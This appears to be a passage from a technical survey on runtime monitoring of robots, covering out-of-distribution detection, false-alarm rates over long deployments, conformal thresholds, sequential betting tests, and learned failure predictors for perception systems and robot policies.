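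A working robot probably meets near inputs much more often than far ones. Its camera is always in the same kind of place, so most of each image is familiar road, pavement or wall, and the unfamiliar part tends to resemble something familiar. Hodge and colleagues give two examples for a European car that reads traffic signs, and both are still traffic signs: a European sign so rare that the network never learned it, and a Chinese sign, which lies outside the conditions the car was designed for. The closed freeway lanes and traffic breaks in Waymo's recent recalls also consisted of familiar objects in unusual arrangements. However, recalls are a biased sample because they include only situations that the cars handled badly. A car that met something very strange and stopped would not appear in them.

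Inputs far from the training data often come from problems with the robot's own hardware. Mud on a lens, a failing sensor or severe overexposure can produce an image unlike any in the training set, and a simple distance score may be enough to catch it. An engineer testing a detector for a pavement robot should therefore report such faults separately from new scooters and unusual pedestrians. If the test set is half noise and half scooters, a detector that catches all of the noise and none of the scooters will score 50 per cent.

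## False alarms and correlated inputs over long deployments

A robot's camera that runs at 10 frames a second for eight hours a day produces 288,000 frames daily. Researchers often compare out-of-distribution detectors at a threshold that accepts 95 per cent of familiar images. At that threshold, a detector would flag about 14,400 familiar frames a day, or one every two seconds. If one frame in 100,000 is out-of-distribution and the detector catches 95 per cent of those, it flags fewer than three such frames a day, so only about 0.02 per cent of its alarms are real.

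The general formula comes from Bayes' rule. If a share r of frames is out-of-distribution, t is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is its false-alarm rate on familiar frames, then

share of alarms that are real = r × t / (r × t + (1 − r) × f)

Catching every OOD frame would hardly change the share of alarms that are real, which depends mostly on the false-alarm rate, f. For half of the alarms to be real, f would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.00095 per cent, or one familiar frame in 105,000. Most benchmarks are too small to measure such a low rate. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on 10,000 independent familiar images, that would show only that its false-alarm rate is probably below about one in 3,300.

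Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, did a similar calculation for surveillance cameras. The detectors scored each frame by its distance from normal training frames, using features from four pretrained networks. With thresholds that caught 90 per cent of anomalous frames, the detectors raised a median of about 26,400 false alarms per hour of video, which is 36,000 frames at 10 frames a second. On scenes from a different dataset, the median rose to about 32,500 and average AUROC fell from 0.704 to 0.499, so flagging nine frames in ten at random would have worked about as well. These were simple detectors, each trained on one dataset from fixed cameras, and training on more varied places might help. But a robot changes scene all day, so the result on new scenes is probably more relevant.

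### Alarms that come in runs

The 14,400 false alarms would come in runs, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If a wet patch of road pushes the score above the threshold, the score stays there until the robot has passed. If each run lasts ten seconds, the flagged frames form 144 runs of 100 frames, about one every three minutes.

Real OOD frames also come in runs. If each real event lasts three seconds, or 30 frames, the robot encounters one about every ten days. Counting runs evaluates the detector more fairly than counting frames, but an operator would still have to check about 1,500 runs of false alarms for each real event.

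An average false-alarm rate may not match the rate on any single trip, as with the average error rate in the earlier fog example. Suppose one trip in twenty is foggy, and engineers set the threshold so that 5 per cent of shuffled images from many trips exceed it. Those images may all be foggy ones, in which case the robot raises no alarms on nineteen trips and a continuous alarm on the foggy one.

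The simplest remedy is to wait for several flagged frames in a row before raising an alarm. If frames were independent, the probability of five consecutive false flags would be 0.05⁵, or about three in ten million. The robot would raise a false alarm roughly once every 11 days, and the rule would delay detection by 0.4 seconds. If false flags come in runs of 100 frames, however, the rule removes none of the 144 false runs. Removing them requires a wait of more than ten seconds. By then, a pavement robot moving at 1.5 metres a second has travelled 15 metres, and a three-second event has ended.

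Averaging the scores has the same weakness. If the correlation between scores is 0.98 for neighbouring frames and falls geometrically as frames get further apart, an average over 1,000 frames is only about as precise as an average over ten independent ones.

A learned monitor can use recent frames without having to wait for more. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, trained one to estimate, from the internal activations of a lidar-based object detector, whether the detector was missing a road user ahead. They tested it on 150 driving scenes with two labelled frames a second. When the monitor used single frames and caught 95 per cent of the frames with a missed object, it also flagged 82.6 per cent of the frames without one. A window of eight frames, covering 3.5 seconds, reduced this to 77.4 per cent, but a window of four made no difference. The best version, which used only the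 earlier layers and four frames, flagged 75.9 per cent. When it had to catch only half of the frames with a missed object, it still flagged 23.9 per cent of those without one.

### Limiting false alarms by rank

Conformal prediction gives engineers a way to set a threshold with a guaranteed limit on false alarms, whatever score they use. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes a version for detecting outliers:

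1. Collect a calibration set of n normal inputs that played no part in training the model.
2. Compute the score of each one, with higher scores for less familiar inputs.
3. Choose a maximum false-alarm rate α, sort the n scores from lowest to highest, and take the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. Flag any new input whose score is above the threshold.

With 999 calibration frames and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 950th lowest score. A new normal frame is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible ranks among the calibration frames. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top 50, which has a probability of exactly 5 per cent if there are no ties. This result depends only on ranks, so it holds for softmax entropy, Mahalanobis distance or any other score.

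A low false-alarm rate requires a large calibration set, because with n calibration frames the rate α can't be set below 1/(n + 1). To allow one false alarm in 288,000 frames, engineers need at least 287,999 calibration frames. With exactly that many, the threshold is the highest calibration score.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives this as the reason its monitor did not match the bound exactly in experiments. With 999 independent calibration frames, the true false-alarm rate typically differs from 5 per cent by about 0.7 percentage points, and with 99 frames by about 2.2. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) develops stronger guarantees that hold for the calibration set actually used, though they sometimes make the test worse at finding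 outliers.

The bound covers only false alarms. A detector that ignores the camera and scores each frame at random satisfies it. That detector flags 5 per cent of both normal and OOD frames, so it misses 95 per cent of the OOD frames. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* explains that guaranteeing detection would require either data on failures or assumptions about what OOD inputs look like. The calibration procedure uses neither. The procedure also does not prevent alarms in unfamiliar situations that the robot handles well.

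### Exchangeability and video

The claim that every rank is equally likely depends on an assumption called exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence as exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same probability, so the order carries no information. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a shuffled pack, although they are not independent, because each card dealt changes what remains.

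The frames of a video are not exchangeable, because shuffling them would make a smoothly moving cyclist jump about. Frames recorded at noon also come before frames recorded at dusk. If the calibration set comes from the start of the day and a new frame comes from the end, their order is not random, and the new frame's rank may be far from random too.

Suppose engineers calibrate a detector to limit false alarms to 5 per cent of frames, using 100,000 frames from ten trips, when one trip in twenty is foggy. There is a 60 per cent chance that none of the ten was foggy. If none was, and if fog raises every score above the calibration maximum, the detector flags 5 per cent of frames on clear trips and all of them on foggy ones. The average false-alarm rate is then 9.75 per cent, almost double the intended limit.

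One partial repair is to give recent calibration data more weight. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* includes a bound for data whose distribution drifts:

false-alarm rate ≤ α + 2 Σᵢ wᵢ εᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of calibration example i, and εᵢ measures how much the distribution has changed since the robot recorded it, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If εᵢ is 0.1 for every example, the limit rises from 5 per cent to about 25 per cent. Engineers rarely know εᵢ. Keeping the calibration set current can also make a monitor miss gradual faults. If a lens slowly clouds over, the set will come to include cloudy images, and the detector will stop treating them as unusual.

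### Evidence as a gambler's wealth

A limit on the false-alarm rate per frame still lets false alarms accumulate for as long as the robot runs. Sequential tests can instead limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, explain them through an imaginary gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each new score before seeing it. Wealth changes according to

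M_t = M_(t−1) × b_t(X_t)

where X_t is the new score and b_t is the bet, a function that is never negative. If nothing has changed, b_t must average at most 1 given everything seen so far, which means that no bet is favourable. If the scores have shifted, the gambler can find favourable bets and wealth grows exponentially.

One simple bet uses u, the share of calibration scores that lie below the new score. If nothing has changed, u is about equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the bet b = 1 + (u − 0.5) averages 1. It multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.4 when u is 0.9 and by 0.6 when u is 0.1, so wealth tends to grow if scores have become unusually high.

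The monitor raises an alarm when wealth reaches 1/d. Ville's inequality, which *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) uses as an alarm rule for monitoring systems in operation, guarantees that

P(wealth ever reaches 1/d) ≤ d

if nothing has changed. To see why, let the gambler stop on reaching 1/d. Expected wealth can't exceed the initial 1, but it is at least 1/d times the probability of getting there, so that probability is at most d. With d = 0.01, the monitor raises an alarm at a wealth of 100, and the chance of any false alarm is at most 1 per cent whether the robot runs for a day or ten years.

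A shift is harder to detect after a long period without change. Each bet placed before the shift tends to lose money, partly because the test includes a small penalty for the limited size of the calibration set, and the gambler has to win back those losses afterwards. Liu and colleagues found that an earlier method's median delay grew about ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 normal scores. Their own method divides the initial wealth among many gamblers who start betting at different times. The gambler who starts just after the shift has no losses to win back, but has only a small share of the initial wealth.

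If the shift comes after a million normal scores, that share is roughly one millionth, ignoring smaller terms. With d = 0.01, the gambler must then multiply it by 100 million instead of by 100. Because wealth grows exponentially, this takes about four times as many observations. Liu and colleagues prove that no method with the same lifelong guarantee can avoid a delay that grows with the logarithm of the waiting time. In tests on synthetic data and distorted photographs, their method detected shifts that came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal samples two to five times faster than earlier methods did.

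Older methods instead control the average time until a false alarm, which allows one eventually but avoids this growing delay. That may suit a robot better if a false alarm leads only to a five-minute inspection. An engineer who can tolerate one unnecessary inspection a month has little reason to accept the delay in exchange for a guarantee that there will probably never be one.

### Why ordinary video can set off the alarm

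Both kinds of guarantee depend on what "nothing has changed" means. Liu and colleagues take it to mean that the scores are independent draws from the calibration distribution. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) describes the wealth in a similar test as the capital of a bettor who gambles against the hypothesis that the data are i.i.d. That hypothesis is false from the start for a robot's video, because nearby frames are correlated, so the bettor's wealth can grow large even when the world has not changed.

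For example, suppose the gambler bets that each new score will fall on the same side of the calibration median as the last one. A win multiplies wealth by 1.46 and a loss by 0.54, which is fair if each side is equally likely. Thirteen wins in a row take the wealth from 1 to over 100. If frames are independent, the chance of winning a given thirteen bets in a row is 1 in 8,192. But in video at 10 frames a second, the score only has to stay on one side of the median for 1.3 seconds, which could happen when the robot drives under a bridge. The alarm would correctly indicate that the frames are not independent, which the engineers already knew.

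*WATCH* (2025) explains that standard conformal martingales, the usual form of these betting tests, continually test whether data are exchangeable or i.i.d. They can be statistically valid and still be the wrong test for a stream of correlated frames.

Sequential tests can still work on correlated inputs, though, if a model has already taken the correlation into account, because they require only that each bet be fair given the past. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) uses this to check a robot's filter, software that estimates a changing quantity and gives a range for it. The check covers 500 consecutive outputs, which are too strongly correlated for ordinary tests. It tests whether each range contains the true value with the stated probability, given everything that came before. A filter that allows properly for the correlation passes. This requirement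 is stricter than being right on average, and the check needs the true values. To monitor a camera in the same way, engineers would need a good model of how the OOD score normally changes from one frame to the next.

### One observation per trip

A simpler approach treats each trip, or episode, as one observation. In *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022) argue that several unusual frames from one episode may provide no more evidence of a shift than a single frame, so they take one random image from each episode.

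Their test pairs each new image with a randomly chosen older one and uses a small neural network to predict which is more recent. If the episodes are exchangeable, the network is right half the time, however it was trained. The gambler bets that the network will be right, and, as above, wealth is multiplied by 1.46 if it is and by 0.54 if it isn't. After each episode, the network also trains on the new image, so it can learn to recognise changes that nobody anticipated. Raising an alarm when wealth reaches 100 keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 1 per cent.

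Luo and colleagues tested this in a flight simulator with an aircraft that taxied along a runway using a camera. They recorded 1,000 taxiing sequences, trained on images from mornings and afternoons, and then presented evening images in order as the light faded. Over 100 trials, they compared their method with two conformal betting tests:

| Method | Average episodes until the alarm | Trials with no alarm |
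| --- | --- | --- |
| Recency prediction | 14.5 | 0 of 100 |
| Conformal test with features from a pretrained network | 37.4 | 1 of 100 |
| Conformal test without learned features | 161.2 | 34 of 100 |

An average of 14.5 is close to the fastest possible, because the wealth takes at least 13 correct answers to reach 100. A tilted camera took an average of 21.8 episodes to detect. In 300 trials without a shift, the method raised two false alarms (0.67 per cent), which is within the limit.

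They also tried it on a small robot that floats almost without friction over a granite table and docks with a visual target. After each docking, they stuck another white strip over the target. The method raised an alarm at episode 21, and the robot first failed to dock at episode 30. Neither of the other tests raised an alarm before that failure. This was a single sequence, but it shows the intended use well, since nine dockings would leave time for someone to clean the target.

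The size of the bet limits what the method can detect. With these factors, wealth tends to shrink unless the network is right more than about 62 per cent of the time. If a subtle shift let the network pick the newer image 60 per cent of the time, it would probably never raise an alarm. Smaller bets could detect that shift, but wealth would take longer to reach 100 after an obvious change.

Testing episodes is also much slower. A robot that makes ten trips a day needs more than a day to supply 13 observations. Luo and colleagues designed the method for gradual change and say that it should not trigger a safety response to a sudden event within an episode. They point out that a fleet would collect observations faster, because each robot could count as a separate episode. Sampling by episode removes the correlation between frames, but trips can still be correlated, because robots in one city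 share the same weather and a three-day fog affects many of one robot's consecutive trips. Sinha and colleagues regard certified detection of harmful shifts during an episode, without the i.i.d. assumption, as a largely open problem.

### Using the results of each trial

The tests so far react to any change in the images, including harmless ones. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, instead test whether the robot is doing worse than it should. They train its policy so that, with 99 per cent confidence, its expected cost on the training distribution is below a calculated bound. Each trial in the new surroundings then produces a cost between 0 and 1. If τ is the amount by which the average cost over n trials exceeds the bound, the p-value (the probability of such a poor result if the new surroundings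 are no harder than the old) is at most

exp(−2nτ²)

The test detects a large rise in failures much faster than a moderate one. In an experiment by Farid and colleagues, a robot arm learned to grasp mugs in simulation, with a bound of 0.1 on its failure rate. Three failures in three attempts would exceed that bound by τ = 0.9 and give a p-value below 0.01. When the mugs were replaced with bowls, the test detected the change after four objects in simulation and three on a real arm. If the arm failed on only three in ten new objects, however, it would typically take 38 attempts to bring the p-value below 0.05.

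A second version of the test limits both false alarms and misses, which conformal prediction alone can't do. It uses measurements of how well the robot performed, and it can return "unknown" when the evidence is weak. With both limits set at 5 per cent, it gave no wrong results on simulated drone flights through obstacles, but it often returned "unknown" when the new surroundings were only slightly easier or harder.

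In one set of simulated flights, Farid and colleagues rearranged the obstacles in a way that hardly affected the drone's performance. Two common detectors based on the network's outputs flagged 100 and 98.6 per cent of the ten-environment test sets, while their own tests flagged 0.1 per cent. On a real drone, their tests raised an alarm after ten flights in a strong wind from a fan, even though wind does not appear in the depth images that the drone's policy receives. The tests did not raise an alarm after ten flights through narrower gaps.

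The test cannot detect anything until the robot has performed badly, which is acceptable if the robot drops a few bowls but not if it hits a few pedestrians. The p-value is also valid only if someone fixes the number of trials in advance. An engineer who checks after every trial and stops at the first significant result will get more than 5 per cent false alarms, a problem that betting tests avoid. Farid and colleagues leave continuous monitoring, and the use of predicted instead of actual costs, to future work.

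### Counting false alarms per run

Some newer monitors check every moment, but their false-alarm rate is measured as the share of normal runs with at least one false alarm, which is closer to what an operator experiences. *RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks a humanoid robot's body sensors 50 times a second, with the limit set at 0.5 per cent of normal runs. If the checks were independent, meeting that limit over one-minute runs of 3,000 checks would require fewer than two false alarms per million checks.

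The gap between methods was wider at the strict limit than in AUROC. In simulation, the strongest existing method had an average AUROC of 0.77 but caught only 38 per cent of the faults at that limit. *RAPT* had an AUROC of 0.92 and caught 72 per cent. Judging each sensor reading separately helped considerably, because many faults affected only a few readings and averaging across all readings hid the change.

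On a real Unitree G1 robot, with thresholds set from three normal runs of one minute each, the monitor caught 56 of 63 faulty runs and raised one false alarm in 15 normal runs. The detection result is promising, but 15 runs are far too few to confirm a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent, and the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2 to 32 per cent. None of the normal runs lasted more than ten minutes, so together they covered at most two and a half hours. One false alarm in that time would amount to three or more in an eight-hour day. Munn and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one robot over short periods and that stricter thresholds delay some alarms and prevent others.

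Scoring whole runs can also be misleading. *EgoOddball* (2026) re-examined the published scores of STAC, a monitor that detects failing robot policies by checking whether their planned actions stay consistent over time. STAC adds up its score during a run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold set from successful runs. *EgoOddball* applied the same rule to a clock, whose score was the number of steps elapsed. Failed runs last longer than successful ones because a robot that never finishes its task usually continues until time runs out. The clock's balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of failed and successful runs it classified correctly, was between 0.89 and 1.00. No version of STAC did clearly better on any task.

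The clock also has a low false-alarm rate, since few successful runs last long enough to set it off, but it gives no early warning. A quarter of the way through the time limit, STAC itself scored only between 0.49 and 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Monitors that accumulate a score over a run therefore need to be compared with a clock and tested at a fixed time early enough for the robot to act on the alarm.

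## Detecting unfamiliar inputs versus detecting failures

A monitor on a delivery robot can raise an alarm because an image is unlike the training data, or because the classifier's answer is probably wrong. The first reason reflects the distributional view described earlier, and the second reflects the competence view. The table gives an example of each combination of familiar or unfamiliar image and right or wrong answer, for a pavement robot whose classifier learned from daytime images.

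| | Correct output | Wrong output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Familiar input** | A pedestrian crosses at noon, and the classifier returns "object" | A person in a grey coat stands against a grey wall, a common sight in the training set, and the classifier returns "clear" |
| **Unfamiliar input** | A pedestrian walks under a street lamp at night, and the classifier returns "object" | A new kind of scooter lies across the pavement, and the classifier returns "clear" |

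A novelty detector should flag both cases in the bottom row, and a failure detector should flag both in the right-hand column. Their outputs match for the scooter and the midday pedestrian, but the novelty detector stops the robot unnecessarily under the street lamp and lets it drive into a person at the grey wall.

### What a perfect novelty detector misses

Guérin and colleagues argue that monitors should target wrong outputs, a task they call out-of-model-scope detection. The scope of a classifier f is the set of inputs that it gets right:

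D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

where Ω(x) is the correct answer. A perfect monitor accepts every input in D_f and rejects all others. Like the domain of competence described earlier, the scope varies between networks, so each network will probably need its own monitor. The target of a novelty detector, by contrast, depends only on the task and the training data. In their view, researchers took up OOD detection as a stand-in for error detection, on the belief that what a network knows is the same as what its training set contains.

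To test how well detecting unfamiliar inputs can stand in for detecting failures, they used three collections of small images as familiar data. They paired each collection with nine unfamiliar sets: three with new classes, three with distorted copies (brighter, blurred or pixelated) and three with adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a network fail. With two network designs, this gave 54 scenarios. Because they knew which set each image came from, they could simulate a perfect novelty detector and count how many of the classifier's errors it caught.

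New classes were the most favourable case for novelty detection, because every answer to an image of a new class was wrong. Even then, a detector that never confused familiar with unfamiliar images caught a median of less than 93 per cent of the errors across scenarios, and all the errors it missed were on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were instead altered by distortions or attacks, it caught a smaller share of the errors and also rejected many correct answers.

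For a robot, 7 per cent is probably far too low, because benchmarks contain many more unfamiliar images than a robot meets. One of their networks got 6.3 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images wrong. Given 10,000 such images and 10,000 images of new classes, it would make 10,630 errors, and a perfect novelty detector would catch 94 per cent of them. If only one image in a hundred showed a new class, 10,000 images would produce about 724 errors, and the same detector would catch only the 100 on new classes, or 14 per cent. (This counts all errors as equally serious, which they may not be.)

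Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors across the 54 scenarios and got different results for novelty detection than for error detection. One monitor, Outside-the-Box, accepts an image only if its features fall within the ranges found in the training set. It was clearly the best of the six at catching errors, but this wasn't apparent from its novelty detection results. An engineer who picks a monitor by its OOD score may therefore miss the one that is best at catching errors.

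If the goal is to detect errors, it makes little sense to use the classifier's own mistakes as examples of normal data. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Removing such images before fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box slightly raised the average share of errors it caught, from 75 to 77 per cent, without changing its average precision of 68 per cent.

Later work has adopted the same target. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose monitor thresholds, judges a monitor by whether it rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, regardless of where the inputs come from. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with camera-based aircraft landing, widens the scope to inputs on which the model is acceptably accurate. This suits outputs such as a runway's position,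 which no estimate gets exactly right.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses almost the same term differently. It defines an input as out of scope if the network's internal representation lacks the features that its final stage relies on. An image can look normal and produce a confident output without activating those features. A monitor can check for them in flight, whereas checking whether an input meets Guérin and colleagues' definition requires knowing the correct answer. However, a network might have all the right features and still get the answer wrong.

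### Failures that nobody has labelled

The main objection to detecting errors rather than unfamiliar inputs is that an error detector has to be trained on labelled examples of errors. Over a long deployment, many of the worst errors will be ones that nobody has seen before. A novelty score needs no examples of failure, so it may be the only warning available when a robot encounters something new, such as an unfamiliar type of scooter.

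Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, explain why it is hard to train a failure detector for robot arms on examples of failure. They watched a single trained policy fail in several ways to put a square part on a peg. It let the part slip early or late, left it tilted in different ways, or never picked it up. A classifier trained on some of these failures may not recognise the others. Collecting failures also takes time. One earlier project they cite needed about 2,000 extra runs.

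This objection is weaker against Guérin and colleagues than it seems, because they describe OOD detection and error detection as ways to evaluate a monitor, not ways to build one. They trained all six of their monitors only on the classifier's training set, with no examples of unsafe inputs. An engineer can build a monitor that detects novelty and still judge it by the errors it catches. Guérin and colleagues also recommend including unfamiliar images in the test sets for error detection, which few researchers had done.

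Part of the objection survives, though, because a test set contains only the failures that somebody thought to include.

### A second network that predicts the first one's failures

A robot on the street isn't given the correct answers that a benchmark includes, but it can sometimes get them from a better sensor. These answers can be used to train a second model that predicts from the raw sensor data when the perception system will fail, an approach called introspective perception. The second model treats the perception system as a black box, whereas the introspective classifiers of Grimmett and colleagues have to provide their own uncertainty estimates.

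Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Perception*, built such a predictor for a small drone that flew through a forest with one forward-facing camera. It worked as follows:

1. The drone's perception software estimated the distance to surrounding objects from the camera images. A planner used these distances to judge which of 78 possible five-metre paths would end in a collision.
2. On data-collection flights, the drone also carried a stereo camera, which measures distance more reliably. The researchers treated its measurements as the truth and gave each image a score, the share of paths that the single-camera system had judged correctly.
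3. A second network learned to predict failure from the current image and from the motion between recent images. It returned a number from 0 to 1.
4. In flight, a number above 0.5 made the drone switch to a short evasive manoeuvre.

The researchers used 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for validation, from summer and winter. They kept each sequence within one set, so the validation images were not near-copies of training images.

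With the predictor, the drone flew more than 1,000 metres on average before the pilot had to intervene, about 11 minutes at 1.5 metres a second. It flew significantly further than without the predictor, and the difference was larger where trees were dense. The manoeuvres account for some of the improvement, because the researchers designed them to give the camera better images.

In a separate test of the prediction alone, Daftry and colleagues discarded the images with the highest predicted chance of failure and measured the distance errors on the rest. For all three methods of estimating distance, these errors were smaller when images were discarded using the second network's predictions than when they were discarded using the perception system's own uncertainty. For the least accurate method, using the system's own uncertainty was hardly better than discarding images at random. As in the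 grey-coat problem, a system that misreads an image can misjudge its own reliability for the same reason.

### Predicting performance by place

A vehicle that drives the same route repeatedly can use a much simpler predictor. Gurău, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *Learn from experience*, kept a record of how well a pedestrian detector had worked at each place along a route. Let θ be the detector's success rate at one place, and suppose that it was right k times out of n. If every value of θ was equally likely beforehand, then θ now has the distribution

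Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

The vehicle treats the detector as failing if θ is below a threshold τ. It then compares the expected loss from driving itself with the expected loss from handing over to a person.

If τ = 0.6 and the two possible wrong decisions are equally bad, the vehicle hands over control when the probability that θ is below 0.6 exceeds 50 per cent. After 8 correct detections out of 10, that probability is 12 per cent, so the vehicle drives itself. It is 75 per cent after 5 out of 10 and 60 per cent at a place with no record, so the vehicle hands over in both cases.

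The labels came from a laser scanner with its own pedestrian detector. Gurău and colleagues compared them with manual labels for 3,627 pedestrians and found a strong correlation. The vehicle needs the laser only while it builds the record.

They drove one route in Milton Keynes, England, eight times over six months, for a total of 60 km. One version of the method used every record from nearby positions. The other used only those from images that also looked similar, so a drive at night relied mainly on earlier drives at night. The table gives results as shares of all frames for the older of two pedestrian detectors, with τ = 0.6 and equal costs.

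| Decision | Place only | Place and appearance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle drove itself | 6.6% | 41.3% |
| Vehicle handed over although the detector was right | 51.4% | 27.7% |
| Vehicle drove itself although the detector was wrong | 1.4% | 12.4% |

These figures imply that the detector made at least one mistake in about 43 per cent of all frames. The appearance-based version used the record to let the vehicle drive itself on stretches where the detector did better, but these were still not safe, with at least one mistake in 30 per cent of frames. The place-only version was wrong 53 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a vehicle that always drives itself, although nearly all of its mistakes were needless handovers.

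Its main advantage is that it needs no live image, so it can mark difficult stretches before the trip begins. Gurău and colleagues cite research showing that a driver may take 15 seconds to resume control and 40 seconds to stabilise the vehicle. Their system's decisions changed far too often to give a driver that much time. In one test with the newer detector, the vehicle travelled an average of one metre between switches.

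Some of the failures were specific to a location. One bicycle rack always produced false pedestrian detections, and images were too dark on entering a tunnel and too bright on leaving it. A novelty detector would not flag the rack after the first few trips because it would be familiar by then, but every trip adds evidence to the performance record that detection fails there.

### Labels from sensors that disagree

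Rabiee and Biswas (2023), in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, criticise earlier failure predictors for requiring engineers to gather enough labelled failures before deployment and for only separating success from failure. Their method keeps learning during deployment and predicts the whole distribution of the error. The difference in labelling is smaller than they suggest, since the stereo camera and the laser had already supplied labels without human help.

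They write the output of a perception system as the true state of the world plus an error:

estimate = x ⊕ δ, where δ has distribution φ(sensor data, earlier estimates)

The symbol ⊕ means addition in whatever form suits the quantity, such as a position or a rotation. The second model has to learn φ, but the robot never observes x, so it checks whether its estimates are consistent across sensors and over time. For example, if the robot estimates from a camera image that a wall is three metres ahead and then drives one metre towards it, the next estimate should be two metres. If it is four, at least one estimate is wrong, and the robot can store the images as training examples of an error.

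Rabiee and Biswas applied this to measuring distance with a stereo camera and to visual SLAM, in which a robot builds a map from camera images while locating itself on it. On data from real robots, they report that the second model predicted errors with high accuracy and that using its predictions significantly reduced errors in estimating the robot's state. They also note that OOD detection cannot capture aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a wall in deep shadow may look familiar but still be hard to measure.

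This kind of label can be wrong when the estimates are consistent but all wrong. When a robot faces a clean glass door, its camera and laser may both measure the distance to the wall behind it. Both distances shrink as expected while the robot approaches, so it would label these images as successes until it hit the glass.

### The failure predictor outside its own training data

A failure predictor also has a finite training set, so it will meet inputs unlike anything in that set, and its output for them may be too high or too low. Daftry and colleagues found that their network flagged open ground, which it had not seen before, as unreliable. That is the desired response, but the training did not guarantee it, and the researchers had no true distances during those flights to check whether the perception system was really failing. A failure predictor can ignore the features that make an input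 unusual, as the model did in the earlier two-feature example, where a strange image got the same score as an ordinary one because it differed only in a feature that the model ignored.

Performance records are more predictable. At a place with no record, the vehicle in the example above assigns a 60 per cent chance of failure and hands over control. But a record based only on place does not account for a new object in a well-known place. If a new bus shelter confuses the detector after a hundred good trips, the vehicle will still drive on if it relies on that record. Matching by appearance helps only if the shelter changes the image so much that it no longer matches older images.

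A failure predictor can be useful even if it often misses failures. Suppose perception fails on half of all unfamiliar inputs and the predictor misses a fifth of those failures. The robot then makes an error without warning on 10 per cent of unfamiliar inputs instead of 50 per cent. But the misses may cluster on particular kinds of input. If neither the perception model nor the predictor was trained on glass doors, both may fail at every glass door.

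One remedy is to raise an alarm if the predictor forecasts a failure or the input is unlike its training data. This catches more failures, but the robot again stops needlessly under the street lamp.

### When the output is a movement

Many newer robots run a learned policy, such as a vision-language-action (VLA) model, and have no separate classifier whose outputs researchers could mark right or wrong. A single movement is rarely a failure, because a robot can fold a towel in several ways and recover from a poor grasp. Researchers therefore usually label whole runs as successes or failures. A good monitor raises an alarm during every failed run and during no successful one.

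FAIL-Detect, a monitor developed by Xu and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute and Woven by Toyota, learns only from successful runs. They reason that failed runs must be out-of-distribution for a policy trained to imitate successful demonstrations. At each moment, the monitor computes a score from the robot's observations and, in some versions, its planned movements. It compares this score with a conformal threshold that varies over the run, since normal scores may differ between reaching for an object and letting go of it.

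The score that worked best uses a network trained on observations from successful runs. The network learns to map these observations to points that follow a normal distribution around zero. Other observations tend to land further out, so the score is the squared distance from zero.

Xu and colleagues tested several scores on four simulated tasks and on two with a real two-armed robot, which folded a towel and wiped up a spill. The best score in each setting had an average balanced accuracy of about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on the real robot, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the best score was chosen after seeing the results. On average, the fastest alarms came before a successful run would have ended, while those from another monitor, STAC, usually came after that point. STAC also took 1.45 seconds of computation per step,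 against about 0.04 for the noise-based score.

The method performs worse when successful runs also look unfamiliar. In one test the real robot started with a crumpled towel and a spatula beside it, and in another it had to wipe with a green towel after training only with white and grey ones. With thresholds set on familiar successes, most versions of the monitor got worse, and some flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Xu and colleagues argue that many of those successes were slow or jerky and perhaps warranted an alarm. Thresholds set on successful runs from the new conditions worked better, but collecting those runs requires the robot to have already worked in those conditions.

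### Whether the plans stay consistent

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a Stanford dissertation from March 2026, gives a starker example of the same confusion between novelty and failure. In one simulated task, two mobile robots had to close a box. The policy's success rate fell from 91 to 41 per cent when the size and shape of the box went beyond the training data. The table shows how three monitors handled these boxes.

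| Monitor | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs left alone | Average time of alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance from familiar images, in the policy's own features | 100% | 0% | 1.6 s |
| Distance from familiar images, in features of the pretrained network CLIP | 100% | 0% | 8.2 s |
| STAC | 99% | 93% | 14.7 s |

The distance-based monitors correctly detected that the boxes were unfamiliar, but they flagged every run, so their alarms could not help predict which runs would fail. Given the results in the middle column, their average alarm time of 1.6 seconds is not impressive.

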